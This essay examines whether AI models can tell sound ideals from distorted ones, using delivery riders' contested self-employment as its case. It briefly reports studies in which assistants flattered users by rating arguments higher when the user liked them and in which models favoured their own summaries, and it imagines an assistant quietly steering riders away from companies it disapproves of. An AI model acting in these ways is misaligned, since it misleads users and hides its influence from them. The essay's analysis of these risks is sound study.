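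The remedy is less clear. The directive doesn't forbid employees to choose their hours, so in principle riders could have both flexibility and sick pay. Companies reply that they could not pay an hourly wage to everyone who logs on, and would have to introduce shifts. Losing that flexibility would matter, and riders ought to have a say in whether the protection is worth it. Médecins du Monde argues that any attempt to give employee status to riders who rent accounts will be futile until the state deals with their immigration status.

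### Recognising a viewpoint is not showing a distortion

Most research on AI and ideology measures how well a model recognises the viewpoint of a text. In a study published in 2025, Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego asked models to place single tweets or sentences on a political scale, then averaged the answers to locate American senators, British party manifestos and speeches on EU policy in ten languages. The best models' placements correlated above 0.9 with those based on experts, paid raters or votes in Congress. Petter Törnberg reported in 2023 that GPT-4 guessed an American politician's party from a tweet more accurately than human experts.

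In *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right*, Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026) criticise such work for treating ideology almost entirely as a position between left and right. One of their examples is a post by someone who resents seeing all white people put "into one box". Calling this person right-wing misses their more specific view that society should stop paying attention to race. They propose describing an ideology as a network of values, attitudes, beliefs and the reasons people give for those beliefs. A program using their scheme might find that recruitment adverts connect freedom with self-employment, and self-employment with personal responsibility for low earnings. This would be a much better description than "right-wing", but it would still describe ideology only in the neutral sense.

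In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested whether models can apply a political theory to a case they have not seen. They described a world of sentient shapes in which those with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council, although no shape chooses its angles. They asked seven models how to make this world just according to Rawls, and according to Robert Nozick, a libertarian who accepted any inequality that arises without violating anyone's rights. They graded the answers like student essays, on recalling the theory, applying it and reflecting on the result. One model did very well, while others gave confused or generic answers.

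These results are limited evidence, because only two graders marked the answers, using their own understanding of Rawls and Nozick, and the models date from 2024. Current models would probably do much better. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can reason *within* a theory. A model could flawlessly defend the rider's contract on libertarian grounds and attack it on egalitarian ones, and the user would still not know whether the company cuts off riders who refuse orders.

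Researchers could test whether a model can tell a sound ideal from a distorted one by inventing pairs of companies that promise couriers, in identical words, that they will be their own boss. One company lets couriers set their fees and see how the app allocates orders, while the other sets the fees itself and suspends couriers who turn down too much work. A model that reacts only to the slogan would give both companies the same verdict. Researchers should also leave the crucial facts out of some descriptions to see whether the model asks for them or condemns the company anyway. No published study seems to have done this.

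### Mannheim's detached intellectuals

An AI that passed such a test might still have a partial view of society, as every human critic does. Mannheim, who thought that social position shapes all political thought, hoped that intellectuals could partly overcome this. Mendel explains in *Mannheim's Free-Floating Intelligentsia* that Mannheim saw these "free-floating" intellectuals as still part of society, "between, but not above, the classes". They came from many backgrounds, and their education exposed them to conflicting outlooks, so he thought they could see a problem from several sides and combine what was right in each.

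The Frankfurt School objected that a society with real conflicts has no harmonious overall view to discover. Raising a rider's fee raises the company's costs, so a critic who has listened carefully to both still has to decide who is right about the fee. Gramsci doubted that intellectuals were as independent as they felt. He thought those who saw themselves as a separate group usually served the ruling class, while others spoke for the group they had come from and whose experiences they shared.

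Horkheimer's criticism of Mannheim in *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930) undermines the job Mannheim gave these intellectuals, though it does not discuss them by name. Mannheim wanted to sort outlooks by whether they fitted their time. His example was a landowner who runs his estate as a capitalist business but still thinks of himself as a father to his labourers. Horkheimer replied that Mannheim could call this outlook obsolete only because he already accepted a theory on which the estate was capitalist. Defending that theory by saying that it suited the times would be circular. Someone has to investigate how the landowner treats his labourers, because combining outlooks will not reveal it.

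If the landowner was mistaken to describe a business relationship as a family, the delivery companies make the reverse mistake by describing something close to employment as a business relationship. In both cases the critic has to look at who gives orders and what happens to people who disobey.

A language model resembles Mannheim's intellectuals in some ways and surpasses them in breadth, because its training text comes from far more societies and periods than anyone could read about in a lifetime. It also earns no salary and belongs to no class. But Mannheim warned that learning from books creates "a false sense of participation" in lives whose hardships the reader has never known. This is at least as true of a model, which may write a moving description of a night shift in the rain although its training text contains very little by delivery riders who rent their accounts.

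The company that develops a model also has interests of its own. AI developers rely on large numbers of people to write and rate answers for post-training, and many of them are self-employed contractors who find the work on online platforms. Some in the United States have sued for employee status. The Platform Work Directive covers online work as well as deliveries, so a developer whose model discusses the directive may have a financial stake in it. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to check the model's answers, though it doesn't show that any developer has slanted them.

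Mannheim's intellectuals could at least argue with one another. If a hundred economists and union lawyers studied the riders, they would make partly different mistakes, and a reader could learn from their disagreements. But when a million people ask one model about the riders, they all get versions of the same synthesis.

Horkheimer's essay also supports a defence of the model. He asked why insight should not depend on a thinker's circumstances as much as error does. A model's answer isn't wrong just because training caused it, any more than a rider's complaint about pay is wrong because his job led him to make it. A developer's influence is a reason to check the answer against evidence, which may support it.

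### Why a self-check settles little

Asking the model whether its verdict is biased may catch a contradiction, a misquoted figure or a failure to consider the company's side. But the model's review cannot settle whether the verdict is biased, because the same parameters produce both, and an assumption that shaped one is likely to shape the other.

Jie Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that reviewing its own answers can make a model less accurate. When they asked GPT-4 to find and fix errors in its answers to school mathematics problems, without telling it which were wrong, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Newer models are far better at checking mathematics, partly because developers have trained them on problems with known answers, but nobody has a comparable set of answers for distorted ideals. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models also tended to rate their own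 summaries above those written by people or other models, even when human judges considered them equally good.

A different model provides a somewhat better check, though a weaker one than it may seem if both models learned from the same websites. Checks from outside the models are more valuable. Before a survey, researchers could have the model predict how many riders would give up some choice over their hours in exchange for sick pay, then compare the prediction with the riders' answers. A large error would reveal a misunderstanding that the model's self-examination had missed. The directive should make other checks possible, since it requires companies to tell workers' representatives which data their automated systems use and how much weight the main factors carry.

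### Are accuracy and consistency external standards?

Radical realists would have the AI avoid moral premises and judge ideals only by accuracy, consistency and sound ways of forming beliefs. If these standards come from outside the society, the AI is still judging the society's ideals by an external standard.

There is a good case that the standards an AI would apply come from outside the society. Suppose a company tells recruits that its riders average €15 an hour, while its own records show €9. The claim is false whatever the country's traditions, even if everyone there admires bold advertising. On this view the standard is external, but the company can hardly reject it, because it invited the check by making the claim.

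The opposing case is that every society already has standards of evidence. Merchants check their accounts and judges compare witnesses, so an AI that does the same is borrowing a local practice. Societies also differ on whose testimony counts and how much proof is enough. A model's idea of good evidence comes largely from the kinds of text its developers favoured, such as scientific articles and encyclopedias. Fraser calls the belief that such standards are safer than moral ones "touching but bizarre".

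Defining "external" more carefully resolves part of the disagreement. A standard is external if its authority comes from outside a society's practices, even if every society uses it. Markets everywhere rely on arithmetic, for example, but seven and five would make twelve without them. Basic accuracy and consistency are probably external in this sense, while detailed rules of evidence are mostly local and open to revision. An AI can use the basic standards without imposing much on anyone, because nearly everyone it addresses already accepts them.

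However, accurate facts and consistency are not enough for an AI to judge whether an ideal is distorted. Accurate figures can show that a company sets the fees, and a consistency check can show that this conflicts with calling the rider a business owner. Neither can show that the rider should care more about sick pay than about choosing his hours, or how much control over another person is too much. The exclusion and means tests rest on the explicit assumptions that domination is bad and that people should direct their own lives. An AI that applies these tests should state those assumptions, so that a user who rejects them can see which conclusions no longer hold.

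### Two ways to be wrong

An AI that judges ideals can endorse a distorted one. If a rider asks whether he is really self-employed, the AI might praise entrepreneurship without telling him that a court could rule that he isn't. This matters because 59% of the riders in the Médecins du Monde survey had already had an accident at work.

The AI can also dismiss a real conviction as delusion. When Spain was preparing a law in 2021 to make delivery riders employees, some riders demonstrated against it because they wanted to stay self-employed. Some of them had presumably calculated that their current arrangement suited them better, and they knew more about their own lives than a critic who might say the companies had misled them. Telling these riders that they suffer from false consciousness is insulting and ignores evidence about what they would lose under the law.

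An AI judging ideals can miss a distorted one or wrongly flag a sound one, and reducing either error usually increases the other. If 20 of 100 ideals are distorted, and the AI detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, it will flag 16 ideals correctly and 8 wrongly, and miss 4. If only 5 of the 100 were distorted, the same AI would flag 4 correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so most of its flags would be false. Nobody knows the true proportion, which is a reason for caution even if the AI is fairly accurate.

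Whether an AI wrongly calls an ideal sound or wrongly calls it distorted may depend on how the user asks. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. If current models still do this, they would tend to tell a company's recruiter that the promise to riders is sound and a union organiser that it is a fraud. A simple precaution is to ask the question from both sides and distrust any part of the answer that changes.

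### Raising questions or acting on the answer

Both errors do less damage if the AI only raises questions and supplies evidence. It might point out that a company's pay figure excludes waiting time, ask how refusing an order affects later offers, and list the groups whose testimony is missing. If its suspicion is unfounded, the company can publish the figures and the riders can say they are content. This would take some time and perhaps cause some embarrassment, but the harm is small enough that the AI can reasonably ask even when it thinks a distortion fairly unlikely.

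This role still gives the AI some power. An AI that constantly questioned riders' contracts and never questioned those of AI contractors would steer public attention even if each question were fair. People can correct for this more easily if they can see the full list of ideals the AI has examined and add their own to it.

Acting on a verdict is more dangerous because the people affected may have no chance to answer. A government might use an AI to remove adverts that it classed as ideological, or an assistant might quietly steer riders away from companies it disapproved of. Software in delivery and taxi apps already acts on its own judgements. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. In August 2026 Dutch regulators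 fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

Those systems judged matters that someone could check afterwards, such as whether a driver had committed fraud. A mistaken judgement about an ideal would be harder to discover, and it might partly make itself true. If a very influential AI taught people that an ideal was a delusion, fewer would profess it, and the AI's owners could cite the new consensus as proof. The source test would then count against the AI's verdict, because the power behind the verdict would have produced the agreement.

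Doing nothing also harms people. Riders wrongly classed as self-employed lose sick pay every month that an inquiry continues, and people at the bottom of a hierarchy usually suffer most from delay. The directive offers a model for a compromise. It presumes employment but lets the company prove otherwise, and it leaves the decision to suspend a worker to a human being. An AI's verdict on an ideal could similarly require a company or ministry to answer with evidence, while leaving the decision to people whom those affected can question and, if necessary, remove.
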